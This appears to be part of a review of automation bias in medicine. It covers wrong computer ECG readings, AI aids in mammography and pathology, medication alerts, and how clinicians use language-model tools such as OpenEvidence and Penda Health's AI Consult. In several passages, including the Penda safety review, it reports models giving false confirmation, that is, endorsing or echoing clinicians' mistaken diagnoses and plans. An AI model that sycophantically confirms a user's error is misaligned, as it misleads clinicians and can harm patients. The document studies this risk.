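### Wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, is a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Most modern machines print an automatic reading beside the trace, and a doctor is supposed to confirm or correct that reading. The doctor can check it against the trace, much as Skitka's students could check the aid against the gauges, but learning to read an ECG takes years.

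Goddard pooled four controlled studies of faulty clinical aids, three of them on ECGs. In the fourth, nurses were less likely to notice medication errors in orders from a computer system than in handwritten ones. Across the four studies, people made errors in 54% of cases with the faulty aid and 42% without it, so most of the errors would have happened anyway. A faulty aid increased the risk of a wrong decision by an estimated 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

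*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) describes two of the ECG experiments. In one, a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, residents (doctors in specialist training) read one set of ECGs with the computer's reading and an equally difficult set without it. Seeing the computer's reading raised their accuracy from 53% to 68% when the reading was right and lowered it from 57% to 48% when the reading was wrong.

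Hillson and colleagues gave primary care doctors ten written cases with ECGs, and half of the doctors also received computer readings. The readings improved diagnoses overall and cut reading time by a quarter. Two of the readings gave the wrong heart rhythm, and only 24% and 10% of the doctors corrected them. These rhythms were difficult to begin with, and the wrong readings raised the error rate somewhat. By Goddard's count, doctors made errors in 40 of 57 cases without a computer reading and in 55 of 63 with a wrong one.

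*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes a different kind of harm. At teaching conferences, 105 residents heard a short case, took a handout from a concealed stack, interpreted an ECG and chose a treatment. Some handouts included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), while the rest had no computer reading.

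The wrong reading made residents more likely to recommend revascularisation, a procedure to restore the blood supply, although it did not significantly affect how they interpreted the ECG. Thirty per cent of residents given the wrong reading recommended the procedure, compared with 10% of the other residents. Among residents who themselves read the ECG as showing ischaemia, the proportions were 54% and 25%.

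This last comparison comes closest in the older literature to testing false confirmation. Both groups held the same mistaken view, and those whose computer reading matched it were about twice as likely to act on it, plausibly because the match made them more certain. However, the residents saw the computer's reading before giving their own, so some may have taken their view from it rather than had their own confirmed. The subgroup was also small, the result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.048), and everyone read the same ECG.

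Goddard's pooled analysis lists 210 decisions for these 105 residents, apparently because it counts each resident's interpretation and treatment separately. This gives the study more weight than it deserves and combines the outcome that changed with the one that did not.

The number of suggestions may also matter. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), computer suggestions improved the accuracy of ECG interpretation overall, but a single wrong suggestion substantially reduced it. Readers' confidence was poorly related to their accuracy, so it would have been a bad guide to which readings needed a second look.

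### Mammograms and tissue samples

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. A reader can make a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark, or an omission error by overlooking a cancer that has no mark. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data-protection law, describes a study in which many readers failed to act when the software had missed an abnormality. Some took the lack of marks on an ambiguous mammogram as reassurance that the woman needed no further examination.

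Challen and colleagues likewise note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. One practical reason to expect this is that a mark prompts the reader to check a particular spot, while an unmarked image gives no hint of where to look.

Results for the older detection software were mixed, however. Goddard's review includes four studies in which inaccurate software reduced both the share of cancers that readers detected and the share of healthy images they cleared. In other studies, one measure improved while the other worsened, and a few found no automation bias. In one of those, the software's false marks were mostly in places no human reader would have suspected, so readers could easily dismiss them. An aid is more dangerous when its mistakes resemble its users' own than when they look absurd, and a chatbot that repeats the doctor's own suspicion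 is an extreme case.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in this setting. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

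| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is about 60 percentage points for the inexperienced readers and 37 for the most experienced. It compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how much worse the readers did than they would have with no advice. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder than the rest. Even so, it is hard to believe that radiologists working alone would have misjudged four out of five of those 12.

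Experience gave the radiologists some protection, which qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are as much at risk as novices. The most experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The run of ten correct suggestions may have contributed to these errors, since the attention-based account predicts that early successes make people less watchful. The experiment had no group that saw an error at the start, so it cannot show how much the run contributed.

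Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells allow a finer measurement, because an expert can move part of the way towards bad advice. In a 2026 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts judged 20 image patches with and without an AI estimate, half of them under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without it followed a wrong suggestion. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate.

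Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. These results partly support the workload prediction. They also suggest that studies that only count errors might miss an effect of workload, because a busy doctor may follow wrong advice more completely without following it more often.

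Experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgements relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. It therefore seems risky to treat a doctor's certainty after consulting an aid as a sign of independent thought. As in Goddard's experiment, some of the reversals might have happened without any advice.

### Wrong readings in real clinics

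In experiments, researchers decide how often an aid fails. To learn how often aids fail in practice, and how those failures affect patients, they have to compare old machine readings with medical records. The best evidence of this type concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding.

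In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004), Bogun, Anh and colleagues re-examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The reading was wrong for 382 of the 1,085 patients. The doctor who had ordered the ECG failed to correct it for 92 of them (24%). Thirty-nine patients began inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 43 received a mistaken final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation.

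Lindow and colleagues did the same for 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden. In the first half of 2016, the software reported atrial fibrillation or the related rhythm atrial flutter in 988 patients, and it was wrong in 89 (9%). The researchers found a doctor's interpretation for 77 of those 89 patients. The doctor had accepted the wrong reading in 36 cases (47%) and corrected it in 41. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None had a major bleed on record, and five later received a correct diagnosis.

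Automation bias does not explain all 36 uncorrected readings, because some doctors would have misread the trace without help, as the comparison groups in the experiments did. Lindow and colleagues note that several of the false readings were hard to detect and that primary care doctors cannot be expert in everything. In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. This was evidently an effective check, although only a minority of the doctors used it.

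Few of the Swedish patients had come because of palpitations, and about half were on routine visits for conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. The machine had probably introduced a diagnosis that the doctor did not already suspect, so these errors are little evidence of what happens when a machine agrees with a doctor's suspicion. A wrong reading can still affect care after the visit because, as Lindow and colleagues point out, a diagnosis tends to stay in the record and influence later treatment.

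Doctors often change computer readings. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automatic reports with the final versions by 104 doctors at a Los Angeles medical centre. The doctors had changed 31.3% of the reports. They removed "anterior infarct", a sign of damage from a heart attack, from 45% of the reports that contained it, and "inferior infarct" from 32%.

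For all terms related to ischaemia, the doctors made 7,290 deletions and only 869 additions. Across all the terms in the study, the numbers were much closer (about 27,000 deletions and 21,000 additions), so the doctors were not just deleting what the software had printed. The software may seldom miss ischaemia-related findings, or doctors may seldom notice when it does. No expert re-read the traces, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

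The proportion of computer reports that doctors changed fell from 42% in 2011–12 to 18% in 2023. The hospital installed newer versions of the software during those years, and a better program needs fewer corrections. But the proportion would also fall if doctors had grown used to accepting the software's output. The least experienced doctors changed 25% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years of experience changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%, so the rate did not rise steadily with experience. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text as a change, so a doctor who changed many reports may have been careful, fussy about wording or wrong.

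Automatic ECG readings still need checking. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared them with a detailed analysis for 526 patients and found mistakes in 193 cases. Missed findings and false findings were about equally common.

### Why doctors follow alerts in experiments and dismiss them at work

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* notes that clinicians frequently override medication alerts in practice, meaning that they dismiss the alert and proceed as planned. Most of Lyell's students did the opposite when they saw a false alert, so the frequency of overrides at first seems to suggest that automation bias disappears outside the laboratory.

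A high override rate does not show whether doctors are making mistakes. Suppose a hospital ward's software produces 200 alerts a week, ten of which concern a drug the doctor should change. A doctor who reads them all and overrides only the 190 useless ones has an override rate of 95% and has made no errors. A second doctor who overrides 95% of alerts without reading them will probably miss nine or ten of the important ones. Telling the two doctors apart would require reviewing the patients' records.

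The second doctor shows alert fatigue, which means paying less attention to alerts after seeing many useless ones. It leads to under-reliance when an alert is correct. To detect it, researchers need to know whether doctors respond less often to important alerts as the number of useless ones grows. Counting overrides is not enough, because pointless alerts raise the override rate even if doctors read every one.

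The reasons doctors type in when they override alerts are of limited help. Lyell's students sometimes overrode correct alerts, usually because the patient needed treatment for the condition or took the drug regularly. Those were poor reasons in the experiment, where every dangerous drug was clearly unacceptable, but they might be sound for a patient on a ward who has taken two interacting drugs for years under close supervision.

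The proportion of useful alerts explains much of the difference between the laboratory and the ward. In the prescribing experiment, half of the alerts were correct, and the students expected more of them to be. On the hypothetical ward, 5% of alerts were useful. In the Swedish clinics, 91% of the computer readings of atrial fibrillation and flutter were correct, and doctors accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. People can respond sensibly to what they have learned about an aid's usual performance and still be wrong about a particular case.

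Obeying an alert also takes more effort on a ward than it did in the experiment. Lyell's students could resolve an alert by removing a drug, which was the easiest response, and no patient went without treatment. A doctor on a ward who removes a painkiller still has a patient in pain and must find an alternative, perhaps after phoning a pharmacist. The alert appears when the doctor has already decided what to prescribe and wants to finish the order. Overriding it takes a few seconds and is often the easiest option.

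Alerts also arrive unasked, whereas a doctor chooses to consult a chatbot. The general practitioners in Goddard's study were more likely to change the prescriptions they felt less sure about. If doctors consult a chatbot mainly when they are unsure, they would probably follow its advice more readily than alerts. But a doctor who only wants reassurance might accept a chatbot's agreement at once and dismiss its objection as easily as an unwanted alert.

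Overriding alerts frequently does not protect clinicians from omission errors. Goddard's review cites Dixon's distinction between compliance, which is how people respond when a system signals a problem, and reliance, which is how they behave when it signals that all is well. Alert fatigue reduces compliance but not necessarily reliance, so a doctor who ignores nearly every warning may still assume that an order with no warning is safe.

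### What each design can measure

The studies differ mainly in what they compare, and this determines which errors they can detect.

| Comparison | Studies | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases with a faulty aid and with no aid | Lyell and colleagues; the ECG experiments | Extra errors that the aid causes, including harm from false confirmation | The frequency of such errors in practice, because researchers choose how often the aid fails |
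| Answers before and after advice | Goddard; Rosbach and colleagues | How often people abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one | Mistakes that the aid endorses; changes that people would have made on a second look |
| Correct advice and wrong advice | Dratsch and colleagues | How much performance depends on the quality of the advice | How people would have done alone |
| Machine readings and medical records | Bogun and colleagues; Lindow and colleagues | How often wrong readings survive and lead to treatment | How many of those mistakes doctors would have made without the machine |
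| Automatic and final reports | Chiu and colleagues | How often doctors change the output | Whether the changes were right |

A hospital could combine the strengths of the experiments and the record reviews by hiding the computer's reading for a random half of its ECGs until doctors had written down their own. Experts could then re-read the traces and count the mistakes in each half. Since correct readings help doctors more often than wrong ones mislead them, hiding the readings would probably leave some patients worse off, and an ethics committee would want a specialist to review every trace before anyone acted on it. With that safeguard, the researchers could not measure the effect on treatment.

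## How clinicians use language models in practice

A chatbot can endorse a doctor's mistake only if the doctor asks about it or includes it in the case description. Researchers now have a good idea of how many questions clinicians ask language models and on what subjects. They know much less about how many of these questions are confirmation-seeking, because that depends on what the clinician believed before asking.

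### How many clinicians use these tools

OpenEvidence, the most popular medical chatbot in the United States, is a free app for doctors that shows advertisements and answers questions with links to research articles. Many of its usage figures come from the company. *Have a thorny medical question?*, a June 2026 New York Times article in the Miami Herald, says OpenEvidence reported that more than half of US doctors used it regularly. The company also reported 30 million questions and consultations in a month, nearly twice as many as six months earlier. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, cites a company figure of over 40% of US doctors, or about 400,000, using it daily.

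Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed the platform's records in a JAMA study in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises the results. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 verified US clinicians sent about 271 million questions, and the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Doctors made up 58% of the clinicians. If their share of monthly users was the same, about 411,000 doctors used the platform in the peak month. The claim of 400,000 daily users therefore looks too high, since nearly all of these doctors would have had to use it every day.

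The JAMA study is the best count so far, but it is not independent of OpenEvidence. Three of its authors work for the company, and the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform.

Independent surveys also find heavy use. The Miami Herald article cites a survey of 1,000 doctors by Offcall, a career information service, in which 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly triple the share who used ChatGPT. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of the 1,692 respondents used AI at work, though much of this use was for paperwork. Nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024.

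For a smaller but more detailed survey, *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues contacted all 70 clinicians who cared for inpatients on the hospitalist team of a large Atlanta hospital in August 2025. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical work. OpenEvidence was the main tool for 28 of these users and ChatGPT for four. The survey had no question about second tools, so it probably understates the use of general chatbots. People who like AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it, which would inflate the reported number of users in any of these surveys.

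### What they ask about

In the JAMA study, 33.1% of doctors' questions concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Requests to confirm a suspected diagnosis therefore made up at most about one question in seven, unless the researchers put some of them in another category. Doctors also seek confirmation when they ask whether a planned drug is suitable, and those questions would count as treatment. If doctors were seeking confirmation in only 1% of all the questions, that would still be 2.7 million questions.

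The heaviest users were doctors who had graduated within the past ten years. Their use was 2.54 times what their share of the workforce would predict, and the figure for doctors still in specialist training was 1.84. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions most easily misled the least experienced radiologists. If the same is true of chatbots, the doctors who use them most may also be the most susceptible to their errors.

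An earlier study from China had very different results. In *Physician Use of Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues analysed 106,942 questions that 989 users sent to ChatGPT models through a Chinese website between August 2023 and April 2024. The users came from an online community for doctors and had free access in return for taking part. A GPT-4-based classifier and a set of rules sorted the questions by topic. About 60% concerned medical research, including translation, editing and data analysis, and only 12.25% concerned clinical practice.

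Even that figure is too high, because more than half of the "clinical" questions were about basic medical science, such as how iron metabolism relates to a form of cell death. Questions about clinical medicine, drugs and surgical techniques together made up only 5.4% of the total. Qiu and colleagues suggest that doctors were reluctant to share patient information and found it tedious to type a full history.

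The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with the tools and users than with any change in doctors' habits. OpenEvidence is a medical reference tool, whereas the Chinese website offered general-purpose models to people who often needed help with English-language papers. Nearly half of the Chinese users were under 25, so many were probably students or very junior doctors. Clinical questions also made up a larger share of those sent from phones (26%) than of those sent from computers (11%), perhaps because people use phones on the ward and computers for writing.

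Trip Database's *What 10000 clinical questions tell us about evidence practice and uncertainty* (2026) also sorts questions by type. It finds that most of the first 10,000 questions to AskTrip, a service that answers clinical questions in ordinary language, are about what the clinician should do.

None of these three analyses separates confirmation-seeking queries from other questions, and the wording alone would often not be enough to do so. For example, the person who asks "Is 15 mg of prednisolone a reasonable starting dose for polymyalgia?" may be a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis and needs only the dose, a doctor who has doubts about the diagnosis and hopes the reply will settle them, or a student revising for an exam. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask for the user's opinion before the question is sent, which OpenEvidence could do for a small random sample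 of its users.

Bagla and colleagues asked clinicians whether they used AI to confirm a suspected diagnosis. The table shows how many of the 36 AI users gave each answer.

| Task | Never | Rarely (up to 25% of the time) | Sometimes (26–50%) | Often or always (over 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering miscellaneous questions | 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Listing possible diagnoses | 5 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Choosing tests or treatments | 5 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
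| Confirming a suspected diagnosis | 10 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| Writing material for patients | 20 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

Of the 36 users, 26 (72%) had asked AI to confirm a diagnosis, but only two did so more than half the time. The users asked for confirmation significantly less often than they asked miscellaneous questions, such as those about a drug's rare side effects.

These frequencies are hard to interpret because the survey didn't specify whether "25% of the time" meant a quarter of all patients or a quarter of those with an uncertain diagnosis. A clinician who sees few difficult cases but checks every one with a chatbot could truthfully answer "rarely".

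The categories also overlap. A doctor who already suspects polymyalgia may ask for a list of possible diagnoses and feel reassured to find polymyalgia at the top. That doctor has sought confirmation but might report only asking for a list. But clinicians may also prefer to describe their use of AI as checking. Bagla and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians thought less of colleagues who relied on AI for their main decisions, though the effect was somewhat weaker for those who used it for verification. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced this pressure.

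The best current estimate, based on 36 people at one hospital, is that confirmation-seeking is common among clinicians who use AI but accounts for a minority of their questions.

### Four ways of entering a case

The model's input also depends on how the doctor describes the patient. For *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (2025), Siden, Kerman and colleagues interviewed 22 US doctors who had each used GPT-4 to work through three written cases. Fifteen had three years of experience or less. The researchers identified four ways of entering a case, and nine of the doctors had tried more than one.

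| Approach | What the doctor entered | Doctors who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | The whole case | 15 |
| Selective copy-paster | The sections that seemed relevant | 6 |
| Summariser | A summary in the doctor's own words | 4 |
| Searcher | A short question, as in a search engine | 7 |

The researchers then classified the chat logs for 253 cases from two randomised trials of access to GPT-4. No approach was linked to better scores, although they had expected doctors who entered more of the case to score higher.

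This does not show that the approaches work equally well, because the doctors chose how to enter each case. A doctor who already knew most of the answer might need only a quick search, while one with little idea of it might paste in the whole case. If so, the doctors who searched would have had an advantage that could hide any benefit of giving the model more information. The researchers also did not assess the accuracy of the model's replies.

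Doctors often searched when they had a clear idea of their answer and needed only a few facts to complete it. One described telling the model, "I'm thinking this, this is what I'm going to put in." This doctor wanted to see whether the data supported the idea, without a computer suggesting a diagnosis first. Forming an opinion first is a sensible precaution against anchoring, but stating it in the question invites sycophancy. The doctor could guard against both by writing the diagnosis down first and leaving it out of the question.

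Some clinicians who pasted the case into the model found its lists of diagnoses useful for confirmation as well as for ideas. The pasted text did not include their own opinion, so the model could not simply repeat it.

A summary can influence the model even if it does not name a diagnosis. Clinicians who summarised cases included what they thought relevant, and one who also tried pasting whole cases noticed that the model then picked up details glossed over in the summary. With real patients, even the full notes are selective, because whoever took the history decided what to write down.

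Siden and colleagues originally planned to record a second feature, "prompt style", meaning what doctors told the model to do with the information, such as list possible diagnoses. They dropped it because they couldn't identify it reliably in the logs. Doctors changed style within a case, and it was often unclear whether they were giving an instruction at all. Prompt style would have been the more useful feature for finding confirmation-seeking queries, and the difficulty of coding it suggests that these queries would be hard to count automatically.

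*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* sorts doctors' messages about a chest-pain case by subject, such as questions about guidelines and questions about the patient. These groups don't show whether the doctor already had an answer.

### Checking the answer against one's own knowledge

*I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 doctors who had used ChatGPT for three mock cases. The doctors compared the model's output with their own knowledge and experience and kept what seemed relevant, an approach the researchers summarise as "physician as filter". How far they trusted an answer depended on what they already knew about the subject, and they were especially wary when the model gave no references.

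A doctor's own knowledge is a good defence when the doctor is right and the model is wrong. A doctor who knows that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy will reject a reply that recommends it to a pregnant patient, and so avoid a commission error.

The same check fails when the doctor's own belief is wrong. A doctor who would be right in 80 of 100 cases without help, and who accepts the model's answer only if it matches their own, will still be right in exactly 80. In the other 20, the doctor either accepts an answer that repeats their mistake or rejects one that differs from it. Their confidence, however, may grow each time the model's answer matches theirs.

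Few doctors are likely to be this rigid. Kerman and colleagues conclude that chatbots may help doctors by suggesting possibilities they had not considered. Recognising a good explanation is often easier than thinking of one. The doctor in the invented polymyalgia case might well accept that the patient's drugs could be damaging the muscles, but only if a reply mentioned it. OpenEvidence's answers about a patient may help because, according to the Miami Herald article, they list the most likely diagnoses and then others that are important not to miss. The article quotes a doctor in Mississippi who says AI challenges his assumptions.

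When the model's reply only agrees with the doctor, the doctor needs a check that doesn't depend on the same belief, such as a blood test or a colleague who hasn't heard the diagnosis. A linked article is a weaker check, as the prescribing experiment showed. According to the French article, the editorial accompanying the JAMA study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the model has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient.

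Doctors may also have limited knowledge of the subjects they ask about. In the JAMA study, 35% to 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. The French article argues that doctors are therefore using AI where its answers are hardest for them to check, which increases the risk of automation bias. The concern is reasonable, but the figures probably exaggerate it. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors treat heart attacks, fractures and miscarriages every week, so a question classed as cardiology may be well within their competence.

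The interviews also rely on doctors' own accounts of what they did. Such accounts can be sincere but wrong, like those of the pilots who remembered checking indicators that had never been there. A chat log combined with a record of which notes, results and references the doctor opened would be better evidence, as it was for Lyell's medical students.

### Plans that OpenEvidence reinforced

In *The Use of an Artificial Intelligence Platform OpenEvidence to Augment Clinical Decision-Making*, Hurt, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) studied OpenEvidence using five past primary care cases. Its answers mostly reinforced the existing plans and seldom changed them.

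That result could mean that the original plans were good and the platform correctly confirmed them, in which case its main benefit was reassurance, or that some plans were poor and the platform confirmed mistakes. To tell which, researchers would need an independent judgement of each plan, made without seeing the platform's answer. They would also need to include plans they knew to be wrong, since only these can show whether the platform flags errors.

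Five cases would be too few even with such a standard. If all five plans had deserved support, the platform's general rate of undeserved endorsements could still be 45%, since at that rate there is about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing five deserved ones in a row. The doctors had also already acted on their plans, so the study can't show whether reassurance would have stopped a doctor from reconsidering in time.

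Other research on OpenEvidence does not show how the platform responds to a doctor who has the wrong diagnosis. The systematic review found eleven studies up to January 2026 and described the evidence as heterogeneous. The Miami Herald article reports that studies have found the platform's answers generally accurate, which is reassuring but does not answer this question.

### A tool that comments without being asked

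The largest studies of a language model in everyday care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who complete a three-year course and then diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The current version runs in the background. When the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to the model. A green tick means the model has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red warning appears in front of the record, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to follow it.

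AI Consult is more like a prescribing alert than a chatbot, because the clinician doesn't choose when to consult it or word a question. Unlike most alerts, it reads free text, including the clinician's own diagnosis, so that diagnosis may influence the model even though the clinician hasn't asked the model to confirm it.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard an abnormal sound in a baby's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credited AI Consult, a language model tool, and said that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home.

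*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the system at 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

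Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. Patients were unevenly spread between the groups. One clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear difference.

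The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so any effect of better decisions is hard to see in two weeks.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the clinician's diagnosis and for the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote and not in what they thought or did. The tool showed no clear benefit on specific measures of care, such as correct antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure, although spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per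 patient.

### How often clinicians followed the warnings

The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It judged 92% of them to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and did not follow it in 23.2%.

Clinicians thus rejected warnings outright much less often than the high override rates for ordinary medication alerts might suggest, but the panel thought they should have followed more of the advice. It considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored the warning in at most 232 of these, so they followed it in full or in part in at least 484, and in most of those they probably did only some of what the model advised. The main problem with these warnings was under-reliance. The panel found only 42 unsafe or inappropriate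 warnings, too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians make commission errors.

An earlier field study shows that an employer can change how clinicians respond. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the software recorded the model's responses but did not display them.

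Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved. At first the figure was 35–40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, which suggests that clinicians were often not reading the warnings or not acting on them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The figure fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it.

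Independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the whole study. In the main period, after the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

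The coaching may partly explain why the field study's results look stronger than those of the later trial, which added no incentives to use the tool. The trial also began only four days after the field study ended, so some clinicians in its control group had probably already used AI Consult and learned from it. In the field study, the share of visits that triggered a red warning in the first place fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the model commented on them.

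However, ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings gives a worse score to those who correctly reject a bad warning than to those who follow it. This matters little while nearly all the warnings are sound, but otherwise the ranking rewards commission errors. Clinicians can also clear a warning by rewriting the note without changing the patient's care.

The green ticks deserve as much attention as the red warnings, because a tick did not reliably mean that the clinician was right. Independent doctors found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the model's last comment on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its last comment on treatment was green. These rates were lower than for yellow or red, so the colours were informative.

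Without a comparison, these figures do not show whether the ticks caused harm, but Penda's records of ticks hidden from clinicians could provide one. Researchers could test false confirmation directly in real care by taking visits where the clinician's first diagnosis was wrong and the model gave it a green tick, then comparing how often clinicians corrected the diagnosis when they saw the tick and when they did not.

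### When clinicians asked for the advice

The first version of AI Consult was closer to a chatbot, because clinicians pressed a button to ask for comments on a case. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits between July and September 2024 in which clinicians had requested a full consultation. The clinicians had already written notes, so many had probably formed an opinion, but they did not necessarily want it confirmed.

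In 62% of the visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the model. In 362 cases, they asked for advice but persisted with a potentially harmful plan even though the model had explicitly given helpful advice.

The reviewers judged the model's advice potentially harmful in 115 cases, and all or part of it appeared in the final record in 67 of these (58%). The researchers calculate that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful than helpful advice, which would be an alarming form of automation bias.

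Part of the gap has a less alarming explanation. The researchers re-examined the 37 cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, whereas acting on beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan. Clinicians who left their notes alone would therefore appear to prefer the harmful advice.

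The endorsements are still a concern because the model gave false confirmation in real consultations to clinicians who had asked for its opinion. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result, but the review had no comparison group, so it can't show how much difference the endorsements made.

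## Randomised trials of access to a model, with and without planted errors

Randomised trials can supply the comparison group that the review of Penda's consultations lacked, but researchers have run few with real patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies of language models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of the 1,048 that used data from real patients, only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

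*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases. These leave out the work of questioning and examining a patient, but researchers know the right answer and can plant errors in the model's advice.

### GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 with a doctor

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 trial in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All the doctors could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had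 GPT-4 scored each part of the answer.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial found no clear benefit. GPT-4 working without a doctor had a median score of 92% on the cases.

A doctor who had copied those answers would have done much better than most of the doctors in the trial. Under-reliance, meaning that doctors received good advice and rejected it, is probably part of the explanation, but the doctors may not have received the same advice. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, and it contained the whole case and all the questions. The doctors had no training in writing prompts, and nobody told them how to use the model, so some may have typed in short questions and got short answers.

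The size of the gap is also uncertain. The researchers ran the model only three times, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, since a model can list all the findings for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a doctor with an hour for six cases has good reason to be brief.

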